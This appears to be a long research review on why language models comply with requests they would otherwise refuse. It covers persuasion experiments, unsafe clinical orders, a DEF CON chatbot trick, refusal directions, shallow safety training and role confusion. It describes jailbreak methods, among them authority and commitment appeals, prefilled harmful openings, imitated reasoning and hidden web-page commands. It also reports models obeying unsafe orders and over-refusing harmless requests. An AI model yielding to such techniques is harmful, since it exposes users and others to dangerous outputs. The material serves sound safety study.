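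Giving a model an expert role can make it less accurate on questions with a single right answer. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) tested six models in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 71.6% without a role to 68.0% with the shortest description of an expert and 66.3% with the longest. In one example from a separate test, the small model Mistral-7B correctly worked out the chance of rolling at least 3 with two dice. When given the role of a mathematics expert, it wrongly counted nine outcomes with a total below 3, when there is only one. Roles did help with tasks where the form of the answer matters more, such as drafting an email or extracting information from a text.

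Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) reached a milder conclusion in *Principled Personas*, which tested nine open-weight models on 27 tasks with more than 21,000 questions in total. Depending on the model and the type of expert, a role helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of the tasks. Many of their roles were a single short sentence, which may explain some of the disagreement, since Hu and colleagues found that shorter descriptions did less damage. The studies also used different models and questions.

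Luz de Araujo and colleagues also gave the models details that should not matter, such as a name or a favorite color. In the worst cases, accuracy dropped by almost 30 points. They counted only the worst result from each group of names or colors, so a typical name or color would lower accuracy less. Even so, if a favorite color makes a model less accurate, the model is responding to something other than the meaning of the request.

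### Jailbreak or instruction

The wide definition allows harmless additions to be called jailbreaks. The argument for doing so is that they work in the same way as attacks on a safety rule, because both are words in the prompt that make a different answer more likely. Some also look like attacks, since the roles and threats that researchers tried on exam questions were also part of the DAN jailbreak.

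However, someone who asks for simpler words or a whole code file wants something that OpenAI's own rules allow. "Instruction" accurately describes both requests. It is also more useful as advice than "jailbreak", because asking for a unified diff or a particular layout helped in the tests above, while appeals to sympathy or greed did not.

"Instruction" fits a promised tip or a threat less well, because neither describes the answer. But "jailbreak" is hardly better for the tests of accuracy, because a model that gets a physics question wrong is not usually withholding the right answer. If any wording that made a correct answer more likely were a jailbreak, "please" would be a jailbreak for some of the Wharton questions and "I order you" would be one for others.

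In nearly all of these experiments, the models were willing to answer from the start. A tip that has no effect on a model's arithmetic might still affect whether it refuses a request.

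## Experiments on persuasion: how far the comparison with social engineering holds

In computer security, social engineering means getting a person to give away access or information through deception or persuasion. In phishing, a common form, an attacker poses as a bank or an employer in an email and asks for a password. Some jailbreaks look very similar, such as when criminals made unverified claims to coding assistants that they had permission.

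At the DEF CON hacker convention in August 2023, more than 2,000 people competed to make eight chatbots misbehave by "just chatting", as the broadcaster GPB put it, instead of using code. In one challenge, a chatbot was supposed to keep a credit card number secret. Ben Bowman, a student who had never worked with AI before, told it that his name was the credit card number on file and then asked what his name was. The chatbot gave him the number, according to New England Public Media (2023). Bowman took first place on the leaderboard.

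Techdirt's *Social Engineering Meets Hacking With Prompt Hacking* argued that Bowman had socially engineered the AI, because he had exploited it with language and not through a flaw in its code. That describes his method well, but the trick would probably not work on a bank clerk, who would notice that "the credit card number on file" is not a name. People who fall for social engineering usually believe something false but plausible, such as that the caller works at head office.

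### Seven principles of influence

A better test of the comparison is to try appeals on a model that are known to work on people. The psychologist Robert Cialdini has grouped many of these under seven principles:

- Authority: people defer to experts and officials.
- Commitment: people who have agreed to something small try to stay consistent, so they are more likely to agree to something bigger.
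- Liking: people prefer to help those they like, and praise encourages liking.
- Reciprocity: people feel they should return a favor.
- Scarcity: people want something more when it is rare or time is running out.
- Social proof: people look at what others do to decide how to behave.
- Unity: people favor members of their own group, such as their family.

A phishing email that claims to come from the boss and demands an answer within the hour combines authority with scarcity.

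### The 2025 experiment

In *Call Me A Jerk* (2025), Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, including Cialdini, tested all seven principles on OpenAI's small model GPT-4o mini. They chose two requests the model often refused, one for an insult and one for instructions for making lidocaine, a regulated anaesthetic.

For each principle and request, the researchers wrote a prompt that used the principle and a control that did not, and tried to match the two in length, tone and context. In the authority pair for the insult request, for example, one prompt said that a famous AI developer had promised the model would help. In the control, the promise came from someone who knew nothing about AI. Comparing the persuasive prompt with a bare request would not have separated the effect of the developer's fame from the effect of the rest of the message.

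The researchers ran each of the 28 prompts 1,000 times and had a model judge whether each answer complied. GPT-4o mini complied in 33.3% of the control conversations and 72.0% of the persuasive ones. The table gives the compliance rates in percent.

| Principle | Insult, control | Insult, persuasion | Drug, control | Drug, persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 31.9 | 72.4 | 4.7 | 95.2 |
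| Commitment | 18.8 | 100.0 | 0.7 | 100.0 |
| Liking | 28.3 | 49.6 | 99.9 | 99.6 |
| Reciprocity | 12.2 | 22.5 | 85.4 | 92.3 |
| Scarcity | 13.2 | 85.1 | 47.9 | 77.0 |
| Social proof | 90.4 | 95.8 | 1.0 | 17.5 |
| Unity | 2.1 | 46.5 | 29.6 | 54.2 |

Compliance rose significantly in 13 of the 14 pairs. The exception was liking with the drug request, where compliance in the control was already too high to increase.

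Compliance with the drug request ranged from 0.7% to 99.9% across the control prompts alone. It was lowest in the control for commitment, which was just the bare question, and highest in the control for liking, which praised human beings instead of the model and then asked the question as a favor. Adding a few sentences meant to be neutral therefore raised compliance by 99 points, while adding a persuasion principle raised it by 39 points on average.

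Something similar happened with the insult request. The control prompt for social proof included the claim that only 8% of other language models had agreed to such a request. If GPT-4o mini tended to copy other models, this figure should have made it less likely to comply, but it complied 90.4% of the time, compared with 18.8% for the bare request. The prompt also mentioned a study and included a statement that the user didn't mind being insulted. These details probably had more influence than the behavior of other models.

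The effect was smaller in further tests. Persuasion raised compliance by an average of 28 percentage points in 70,000 more conversations, which used three other insults and two other drugs. Meincke and colleagues also ran a pilot on the larger GPT-4o with 49 combinations of principle and request. The model always complied with the control prompt in 12 combinations and never complied with either prompt in 10. In the other 27, persuasion raised compliance from 23% to 33%. The average increase across all 49 would be at most 6 points.

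### The 2026 experiment

The same researchers and one new colleague then ran a more rigorous test, which the journal PNAS published in May 2026. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, all set to reason in writing before answering. The researchers asked the models for help making six regulated substances, each from a different category, such as stimulants or barbiturates.

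After a pilot, the researchers picked these substances from those that the models sometimes helped with and sometimes refused. This left room for compliance to rise or fall, but the results apply to borderline requests, not to those that models refuse most firmly.

They ran every combination of model, substance, principle and prompt type 500 times, for a total of 126,000 conversations. Compliance rose from 35.3% with the controls to 51.3% with persuasion. *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026) reports that these figures include partial answers. A partial answer named some of the chemicals but left out details such as quantities or temperatures, so not all of the 51.3% were usable instructions. The odds of compliance rose by a factor of about 1.9 and the compliance rate rose by less than half, although Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's own publication,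 reported that persuasion more than doubled the odds.

| Principle | Control (%) | Persuasion (%) | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 47 | 83 | 36 |
| Unity | 23 | 45 | 22 |
| Social proof | 57 | 76 | 19 |
| Authority | 25 | 35 | 10 |
| Scarcity | 54 | 63 | 9 |
| Liking | 19 | 26 | 7 |
| Reciprocity | 24 | 31 | 7 |

Without the commitment principle, the average increase would be about 12 points. Meincke and colleagues warn against ranking the principles by these results, because the effect of each one depended heavily on how they worded it.

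Compliance rose for all three models under every principle, and 19 of the 21 increases were statistically significant. Some were very large. When the question about one steroid came from a sister instead of a stranger, Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance rose from 6% to 66%. Under the commitment principle, GPT-5 mini's compliance rose from 32.7% to 65.8%.

The controls were better matched than in 2025. In the authority example, both prompts include the same famous scientist and the same stranger, and only the person asking the question changes. This makes it harder to attribute the difference to the presence of a famous name.

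However, a matched control doesn't show whether the added text works better than adding nothing. The control for commitment was again the bare question, and it got at least a partial answer 47% of the time. The persuasive prompts for authority, liking, reciprocity and unity all did better than their own controls but worse than the bare question. So by the wide definition, these four prompts were not jailbreaks on average, though one could still be a jailbreak for a particular model and substance.

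The increase was also much smaller than the 39-point increase of 2025. The researchers point out that the earlier model was smaller and was not a reasoning model, and that an insult is an easier request. The newer models' reasoning sometimes included remarks that the user was flattering them. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that compliance rates "plummet" when a model detects a tactic, so they had to make the time pressure less obvious. An ordinary user's first attempt at persuasion might therefore do worse than the prompts in the table.

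### Unsafe orders in a hospital

Authority is a particular concern in medicine, where junior staff may carry out a senior colleague's dangerous instruction. *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on cases in which someone asked for something unsafe, such as skipping the check on a critical test result. The researchers invented some cases and made others by adding a contradictory request to real hospital discharge recommendations. The model had to choose one of four actions, two of which were unsafe.

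The researchers presented each case without pressure and under six kinds of pressure modelled on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which people gave what they believed were severe electric shocks because an authority figure told them to. The pressures included a superior's order, urgency, and a statement that others had already complied. The researchers worded each one in three ways, so the results depend less on a single phrasing than those of the persuasion experiments. They also ran every case with and without a one-sentence reminder to verify or escalate anything that conflicted with policy or patient safety. The models produced about 10.1 million answers in total.

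Without the reminder, models chose an unsafe action 14.3% of the time with no pressure and 16.0% of the time under pressure from authority. The rates for urgency and peer pressure were between 14.3% and 15.3%. A superior's order added less than two percentage points, so most of the unsafe choices would have happened without it. The effect of pressure was statistically significant, but with ten million answers almost any difference would be.

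The reminder had a much larger effect. It reduced unsafe choices under authority from 16.0% to 9.6%. In the cases based on real discharge recommendations, it reduced them from 46.6% to 24.5% across all conditions. Omar and colleagues report an overall fall from 16.6% to 10.1%. Both overall rates are higher than the rate for any single condition, which is impossible for an average, so some figures must be wrong or cover different sets of answers. Still, the reminder reduced unsafe choices in every comparison they report.

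Omar and colleagues conclude that models obey unsafe orders and respond consistently to authority. The claim about obedience has better support than the one about authority, because the models followed many unsafe instructions that came with no pressure. No clinicians took the same test, so it can't show whether the models were more obedient than people.

Another experiment found a similarly small effect of rank. Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) had six models act out conversations between people of unequal status, such as a school principal and a teacher, in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* Characters complied with unsafe requests 2.0 to 3.7 percentage points more often when the request came from the higher-ranking character. GPT-5's compliance, for example, rose from 5.2% to 7.4%. These gaps are uncertain because the model that judged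 the conversations agreed with human judges only about four times in five.

Vijjini and colleagues also told the models about the effect and asked them not to show it. GPT-5's compliance fell to 0.2% for low-ranking requesters and 0.3% for high-ranking ones. Because it fell for both, the instruction probably worked as a general safety reminder and did more than remove deference to rank.

### Why persuasion might work on a model

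Meincke and colleagues call the models' behavior "parahuman", meaning that they act as if they had human motives, although they lack human experience. They think this behavior most plausibly originates in the training text. In books and online conversations, people often defer to experts, return favors and keep their word, so a model trained to predict such text may learn that agreement tends to follow a claim of expertise, a favor or a promise. Post-training could strengthen the pattern, because human raters reward answers that seem polite and cooperative.

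Meincke and Shapiro gave Dolan some support for this account. They said that telling a model about a survey of people made it more likely to follow the survey's advice, while a survey of AIs had no effect, as one would expect if the model had learned from human crowds. But the crowd in the 2025 insult prompt consisted of language models, and raising the share that had complied from 8% to 92% increased GPT-4o mini's compliance by 5.4 points. The difference between human and AI crowds may therefore apply only to newer models.

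A simpler explanation is that any change of context can make a refusal more or less likely, whether or not the new words have social meaning. The wide range of the 2025 controls favors this explanation. It doesn't rule out an effect of social meaning, but it means one pair of prompts can't establish that effect. Running the same two prompts 1,000 times gives a precise estimate for those prompts but very little information about other ways of expressing the principle.

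The added text may also change what the request seems to be. For the insult request, the 2025 experiment tested unity with a pair of prompts. In the control, the user said that few people understood them. Compliance was 2.1%, compared with 18.8% for the bare request, and the sample reply sympathised with a user who seemed to be having a hard time. The persuasive version added that the model did understand the user and felt like family. Compliance rose to 46.5%, and the sample reply treated the request as playful. The increase may have come from the appeal to family, or just from the message sounding less sad.

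The same could be true of the drug requests. A question from a sister may suggest a more innocent purpose than one from a stranger, and a human chemist might make the same distinction. On this reading, the model is drawing a reasonable conclusion from a claim it can't check rather than giving in to pressure.

With commitment, the conversation already contains an answer to a similar question, so the model may also be continuing the pattern. The control in the 2025 and 2026 experiments was the question with no earlier exchange, so they can't separate the effect of having agreed before from the effect of having an example in the prompt.

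*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) used more controls to study a related technique, in which someone makes a large request, gets a refusal, and then asks for something smaller. In the original field experiment on people, this raised agreement to the smaller request from 16.7% to 50.0%, although later studies usually found a small effect. Jordan tried the technique on nine models with 60 smaller requests, each for a critical opinion about some type of institution. The large request asked the model to rank every institution of that type and declare the ranking objectively correct.

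The technique raised compliance on four of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 5 answered the smaller request 29.3% of the time when that request came first and 65.8% of the time after refusing the larger one. But compliance fell on GPT-5.6 sol, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, where it dropped from 24.7% to 1.7%. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash showed no significant change. None of the three models that had responded to all seven principles in the PNAS study showed a reliable benefit from this technique.

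If models had simply absorbed human patterns of agreement, the technique should have affected them all in the same direction, since their training texts are likely to overlap heavily. Differences in post-training could explain the reversal, but the parahuman account would then need to include an explanation of which human patterns survive post-training. In all nine models, a smaller request succeeded more often after the model refused a larger version of it than after the model refused a request on another topic, which suggests that the concession itself had some effect.

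Jordan also checked whether any earlier exchange makes a model more compliant. Every model complied less often with a request after answering a harmless factual question on the same topic. If this applies to other kinds of request, commitment can't work just because the model has answered something before. The earlier answer would have to resemble the one the user wants.

Whether a model answers can depend more on what a request asks for than on the persuasion around it. Jordan took 265 borderline requests that models sometimes refused, all for something usable such as instructions or code, and had them rewritten to ask for an explanation of the same topic. The models answered 263 of the new versions on all four attempts, compared with about 29 expected if the rewriting had made no difference. The rewriting doesn't count as persuasion, because the user gets a less usable answer, but it shows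 why a persuasive prompt and its control must ask for exactly the same thing.

Several experiments could help separate the explanations:

- Write dozens of versions of each principle and each control. If the principle matters, most persuasive versions should beat most controls, and the result should hold for new wordings.
- State the purpose of the request in the same words in both prompts. If the advantage of persuasion then disappears, it probably came from a different reading of the request.
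- For commitment, present the earlier answer as the work of another assistant. An effect of the same size would point to pattern continuation, because the model would have no earlier agreement of its own to be consistent with.
- Compare a model before and after post-training. An effect that is already present beforehand must come from the training text or the prompt.

Vijjini and colleagues came close to the last of these. They compared versions of two models before and after preference training, a later part of post-training, and found little difference in the effect of rank. They conclude that the effect arises mainly from the original training text and the conversation. But the earlier versions had already learned from sample conversations, which could have caused the effect. Studying a model's internals could provide other evidence about the causes.

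### Where the analogy works and where it fails

Jailbreaking resembles social engineering most closely in its methods. Both use ordinary language, need no programming skill, and often depend on a claim that the target does not check. A receptionist who doubts a caller can phone the company back, but a chatbot usually has only the conversation to go on.

The defences are also somewhat similar. In *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks*, a review of research on human victims, Montañez, Golob and Xu (2020) found that awareness of the danger doesn't necessarily make people less vulnerable. Telling a model to watch for danger had a clearer benefit in the hospital experiment, but in the authority condition the model still made an unsafe choice in nearly one answer in ten.

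The reasons people and models fail are less alike. According to Montañez and colleagues, heavy workloads make people more vulnerable to social engineering, and stress may make them worse at spotting deception. A person in a hurry has less time to notice that something is wrong. In the 2025 experiment, the scarcity prompt stated that GPT-4o mini had only 60 seconds to help, and the rate at which the model insulted the user rose from 13.2% to 85.1%. The prompt did not reduce the time the model had, so if a deadline works on both people and models, it must work in different ways.

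An attacker also gets more chances with a model. A clerk who gets the same strange call 20 times will become suspicious and may warn colleagues, but a model in a fresh chat normally has no record of earlier attempts. Claude Haiku 4.5 complied 6% of the time when the question about the steroid came from a stranger. If attempts are independent, the chance of getting at least one answer in 18 fresh chats with that prompt is about 67% ($1 - 0.94^{18}$), roughly the same as in a single attempt with the sister prompt.

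Retrying works only if the model sometimes complies, though, and for many requests it seems not to. Jordan took the prompts each model had refused, left out the most harmful ones, and sent the rest to that model four more times. Depending on the model, only 1.9% to 15.0% of these prompts got a mixture of refusals and answers. Insisting within a single conversation also has limited success. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a test in which users' messages kept repeating a false statement. Seven models agreed with it in 0.08% to 12.3% of their replies. That test measured agreement with falsehoods, so it is only indirect evidence about refusals.

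Experience protects people more directly than it protects chatbots. Montañez and colleagues report that falling for a phishing attack makes people much less likely to be fooled again, but only if the attack harmed them. A successful jailbreak doesn't make a model harder to jailbreak again unless its developer retrains it or adds a filter. But one update can protect every user of the model at once, as Anthropic tried to do with its new filter for Fable 5, whereas a company has to train its staff person by person. The company running the chatbot can also keep records that the model doesn't have, and suspend users who repeatedly attempt jailbreaks.

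Finally, some text that has worked on models, such as gibberish strings, would mean nothing to a person. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), a test for AI systems that browse the web, lists Cialdini's principles separately from manipulations designed for language models, such as appended strings. A person could understand Bowman's request for his own name but would be unlikely to fall for it. A company that tested its chatbot only with tricks that work on its employees would miss both kinds of attack.

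## Studies of what added text changes inside the model

Adding a few words to a prompt can bring back an answer that post-training has only made less likely. Researchers can see this happen by comparing prompts and replies, but they learn little about why. Since 2024, they have looked for the cause in the numbers a model computes as it reads a prompt and writes a reply. This work requires access to the model's internals, so most of the evidence comes from models that anyone can download, many of them much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

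### Two gaps in safety training

Much of this work builds on *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which suggested two reasons why safety training fails, which it called competing objectives and mismatched generalization.

Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, but a prompt can make these objectives compete. In a harmless example, a user asks why they get dizzy when they stand up, and the model by default adds advice about when to see a doctor. The user then insists on a six-word answer. "Blood pressure drops when you stand" follows the instruction but leaves no room for the advice.

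Mismatched generalization occurs when a model understands kinds of text that its safety training did not cover. Suppose a developer used only English examples to teach a model to give the medical advice, but the model also learned to read Welsh from its general training text. If someone asks in Welsh about dizziness, the model might explain the cause and omit the advice.

Wei and colleagues designed attacks around these two ideas and tried them on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. Such attacks succeeded on more than 96% of the harmful requests they tested. On GPT-4, the effect disappeared when they replaced the key phrase with a neutral greeting or reversed the added instructions, so the wording mattered and not just the presence of extra text. These results are only indirect evidence about the causes, because an attack can succeed for reasons other than the theory that inspired it. Two years later,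 *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the two causes as a prominent hypothesis and said the reasons for such failures were not well enough understood.

### A direction that tracks refusal

A model processes text in a series of steps called layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Each list is often thousands of numbers long. It can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number, and a direction in that space is one way the lists can differ.

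To find a direction that tracks refusal, researchers compare the average list for harmful requests, most of which the model refuses, with the average for harmless ones:

$$r = \bar{h}_{\rm harmful} - \bar{h}_{\rm harmless}$$

The refusal signal for a new prompt is how far its list lies along *r*. Suppose each list had only two numbers, with averages of (6, 3) for harmful requests and (2, 0) for harmless ones. The difference is (4, 3), with length 5, so the signal for a list (*a*, *b*) is (4*a* + 3*b*)/5. The harmful average scores 6.6 and the harmless average 1.6. A request without added text at (6, 2) would score 6.0. If added text moved it to (3, 0), its score would fall to 2.4, close to the harmless average.

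Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a direction in the activations linked to refusal in each of 13 open chat models. When they strengthened the signal along this direction, the models refused harmless requests. Google's Gemma 7B, for example, normally listed the benefits of yoga, but with a stronger signal it declined on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. When they weakened the signal, the models answered harmful requests. They changed only the activations and not the prompts, so the results show that the direction affects refusal and does not just accompany it.

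Arditi and colleagues also measured how added text changes the signal. They gave the small model Qwen 1.8B Chat 128 harmful requests in three forms: plain, with a string of gibberish that works as a jailbreak, and with a random string of the same length. The signal was high for the plain requests and stayed high with the random string. With the jailbreak string, it fell to about the level of harmless requests, and the parts of the model that contributed most to it drew less on the request and more on the added string.

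The random string is a good control because it rules out the possibility that any extra text would lower the signal. But the test covered only one string and one small model, and Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the direction might represent something other than refusal, such as danger.

### Judging harm and refusing

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separated these two possibilities by comparing activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last of the formatting tokens that follow it. Activations at the end of the request grouped requests by whether they were harmful, even when the model refused a harmless request or complied with a harmful one. Activations at the last formatting token grouped requests by whether the model would refuse.

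Zhao and colleagues tested whether the harm signal and the refusal signal do different things by giving the model harmless requests, each followed by a question about whether the request could cause harm. Strengthening the harm signal tended to change the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly", while strengthening the refusal signal usually left it at "No", even though the same change makes models refuse harmless requests. This is causal evidence that a model's refusal can change without a change in its assessment of harm.

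The separation between the harm and refusal signals also appears in the model's mistakes. Some harmless requests that a model refused had activations resembling those of other harmless requests, so the refusal did not come from a misjudgment of harm. With some jailbreaks, the refusal signal was low but the harm signal stayed high. A detector built on Qwen2's harm signal correctly classified 75% of a set of persuasive jailbreak prompts, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model. For most of these prompts, then, persuasion does not seem to work by making the request look more innocent.

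Other kinds of added text do lower the harm signal. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured both signals in Llama 3.1 8B for three kinds of successful jailbreak and found similar patterns in Qwen 2.5 7B. The table also shows what happened once the model began to answer.

| Prompt | Harm signal before the answer | Refusal signal before the answer | Both signals during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
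| Plain harmful request | High | High | High |
| Role play such as DAN | High | Low | High |
| Request reworded by another model | Low | High | High |
| Request disguised as computer code | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Harmless request | Low | Low | Low |

Competing objectives would predict the role-play result, since the model still registers the request as harmful but follows the instruction to play a part. The code result fits mismatched generalization, because the model barely registers the disguised request as harmful. The reworded requests are harder to explain, because the refusal signal was high and the model answered anyway. This signal alone therefore cannot determine whether the model refuses.

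In all three cases, some sign of harm reappeared while the model was writing. Chua and colleagues think it came too late to change the answer. They then trained models so that the two signals rose together before and during the answer. Average attack success fell by a factor of about 4.7, and the models refused fewer harmless requests. The training also included ordinary practice in refusing harmful requests, so linking the signals may not account for all of the improvement.

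### Whether one direction is enough

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used a different search method and found several directions in the model's activation space that each influenced refusal independently. They also found regions of that space in which every direction influenced refusal. The claim that a single direction controls refusal has therefore not held up well.

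In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) studied 11 categories of refusal in Gemma 2 9B. Besides safety refusals, these included refusals of requests with missing information, refusals of requests for things the model cannot do, and mistaken refusals of harmless requests. They found a direction for each category and compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Typical values were 0.4 to 0.6, and the directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to the rest.

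Strengthening any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect, making the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for more details. Weakening the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the model still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete or beyond its abilities. So safety refusals and requests for missing details depend partly on the same internal processes and partly on different ones. Joad and colleagues say that their interventions test whether the directions are relevant to refusal, not whether the model normally uses them to refuse.

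Different jailbreaks may also need different explanations. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) examines why a particular jailbreak worked on a particular request. Its method searches for the smallest set of internal changes that would make the model refuse again. Six changes were enough on average, while earlier methods often failed after 20. This is stronger evidence than a drop in a signal, because making the changes restored the refusal.

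*harmfulness directions in olmo*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns that a direction can appear to detect harm when it is really responding to superficial features, such as particular words. This could be true of any of these directions. Tests on requests worded very differently from the original examples help to rule it out.

### The first few words of an answer

Much of the effect of safety training seems to be on the first few words of a reply. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, which began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The version of the model without safety training gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers started that version's replies with a stock refusal phrase, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on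 the phrase. The model had already learned from ordinary text that a refusal naturally follows such an opening.

To see where training had changed the model, Qi and colleagues had both versions process the same harmful answers and compared their predictions at each token. Let $p_k(v)$ be the probability that the safety-trained version gives to token *v* at position *k*, and $q_k(v)$ the probability from the version without that training. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is

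$$D_k = \sum_{v} p_k(v) \log \frac{p_k(v)}{q_k(v)}$$

The divergence is zero if the two versions make identical predictions. If only two tokens were possible, and one version gave them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 while the other gave each 0.5, it would be about 0.37 using natural logarithms. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later in the answer.

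Training can make a harmful answer much less likely by changing only its first few tokens, because the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If training cuts the probability of the first token from 0.5 to 0.001, the whole answer becomes 500 times less likely even if nothing else changes. But once that token is in place, the rest of the answer is as likely as it was before training. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama 2 7B Chat produced harmful content 42.1% of the time, compared with almost never for the plain requests. They changed only the opening, so the first few words caused the difference. Added text that affects how a reply begins can therefore affect everything after it.

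Qi and colleagues think the model has little chance to learn to stop partway through a harmful answer because people rarely write training examples that start to give harmful instructions and then refuse. They wrote 256 such examples and trained the model further on them. When the model was given five tokens of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful content fell from 42.1% to 2.8%, and with 40 tokens it fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. The training helped less against gibberish strings, whose success rate on the same requests fell from 36.5% to 18.4%.

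Later attempts have gone further. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) raised training's average suppression of harmful text between the 20th and 100th tokens from 3.3 to 9.0 on a logarithmic scale. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, reports a divergence that stays high throughout replies to harmful requests and low throughout replies to ordinary ones. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model writes an assessment of the conversation and commits to a decision before it replies, which spreads the effect of training over the assessment. Overwriting the decision made replies safer or less safe, so the decision influences the reply.

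A developer can also use the harm signal that returns partway through an answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that interrupting an unfinished answer with the marker that opens the assistant's turn triggered stronger refusals than checking the prompt alone.

Shallow safety training may not be the whole problem. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that a model tends to continue whatever it has started, so training must also teach it to break off a harmful answer at any point. Reasoning before answering does not guarantee safety either. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that many poorly aligned reasoning models kept a strong refusal signal through most of their reasoning but lost it just before replying. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) accepts that safety training can be shallow in some models but rejects the conclusion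 that safety as a whole is just a filter added at the end.

### Telling who is speaking

A chatbot's prompt contains text from several sources, and the software labels each part with a role, such as system, user or tool (material the application has fetched, such as a web page). Models that reason before answering have another role for their own reasoning. Developers train models to give some roles more authority than others. This training protects the system prompt only if the model keeps track of which text has which label.

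In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) put the same passages of web text under different labels and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from a model's activations. Because the text was identical, the classifier could learn only from the differences the labels caused.

The researchers then applied the classifier to a harmless conversation about gardening with the open model gpt-oss-20b. With the correct labels, the classifier gave the model's reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. With no labels, the average was 83%. When the researchers labelled the whole conversation as user text, the reasoning still scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text. Style also counted for more than labels inside the models in a test of 200 real conversations across four models, where text written by users but labelled as tool output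 still scored between 76% and 88% as user text.

Attackers can exploit this by imitating a style, although they cannot change the labels. Ye and colleagues wrote text resembling a model's own reasoning and added it to 313 harmful requests. OpenAI's GPT-5 models, o4-mini and two gpt-oss models had answered at most 4% of these requests when asked plainly or with standard jailbreaks. With the imitation reasoning, the success rate was 17% to 52% for the GPT-5 models and above 80% for the others. Absurd arguments worked about as well as plausible ones, with success rates of 60% and 63%.

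When another model rewrote the imitation reasoning in a different style but kept its argument, the average success rate fell from 61% to 10%. This is good evidence that style causes the effect, though a rewrite may change more than style. The evidence about what happens inside the model is weaker. Across 626 attempts, the success rate was 9% in the group whose added text the classifier scored as least like reasoning, and 90% in the group it scored as most like reasoning. Ye and colleagues measured these scores but did not change them directly, so the scores predict success but do not prove that role confusion causes it. They also had no access to the internals of the GPT-5 models, so their classifier results come only from open models.

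Role confusion is some reason to treat jailbreaks and other prompt injections together. In a separate test, Ye and colleagues hid commands in web pages that an AI agent was summarising. The attack's success rate rose from 2% to 70% as the hidden command registered more strongly as user text. Role confusion doesn't explain every jailbreak, because a user who claims to be a nurse is still writing as a user.

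### Why a jailbreak may work on several models

Some jailbreaks written for one model also work on others, which suggests that not all of them exploit flaws specific to one company's training. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) studied this in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, using 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They applied 33 kinds of jailbreak to 313 harmful requests, producing 10,329 prompts, and collected ten answers to each prompt from every model.

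The researchers measured how similar the models were using 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found the 100 others with the closest activations in one model and counted how many were also among the closest 100 in another. For example, two models count as more alike if both place a question about bread close to one about cakes. No pair of very similar models showed weak transfer of jailbreaks. Some dissimilar pairs also shared many jailbreaks, so similarity was not necessary for transfer.

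That result is a correlation, and similar models may share other things, such as training data. Angell and colleagues therefore trained three models to imitate how a model from another family answers harmless requests. In one pair, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three, jailbreaks that worked on the imitator became more likely to work on the model it had imitated. Imitation therefore increased transfer, even though the training included none of the imitated model's answers to harmful requests. It is less certain that greater similarity caused the increase, because imitation also changes other things about a model, and similarity and transfer did not rise in step.

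Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit how models represent text in general, and that developers should add separate filters. But differences in post-training may still matter, since Jordan's technique of starting with too large a request worked on some models and backfired on others.

### Harmless requests

Most of these experiments concern safety refusals, but similar methods work on harmless behavior. *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (2024) applied them to instructions about format and length, such as a limit of three sentences. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) measures the effect of an added instruction by subtracting the activations without it from the activations with it. For both refusals and harmless behavior, added text changes a model's activations, and researchers can partly imitate the effect by changing the activations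 directly.

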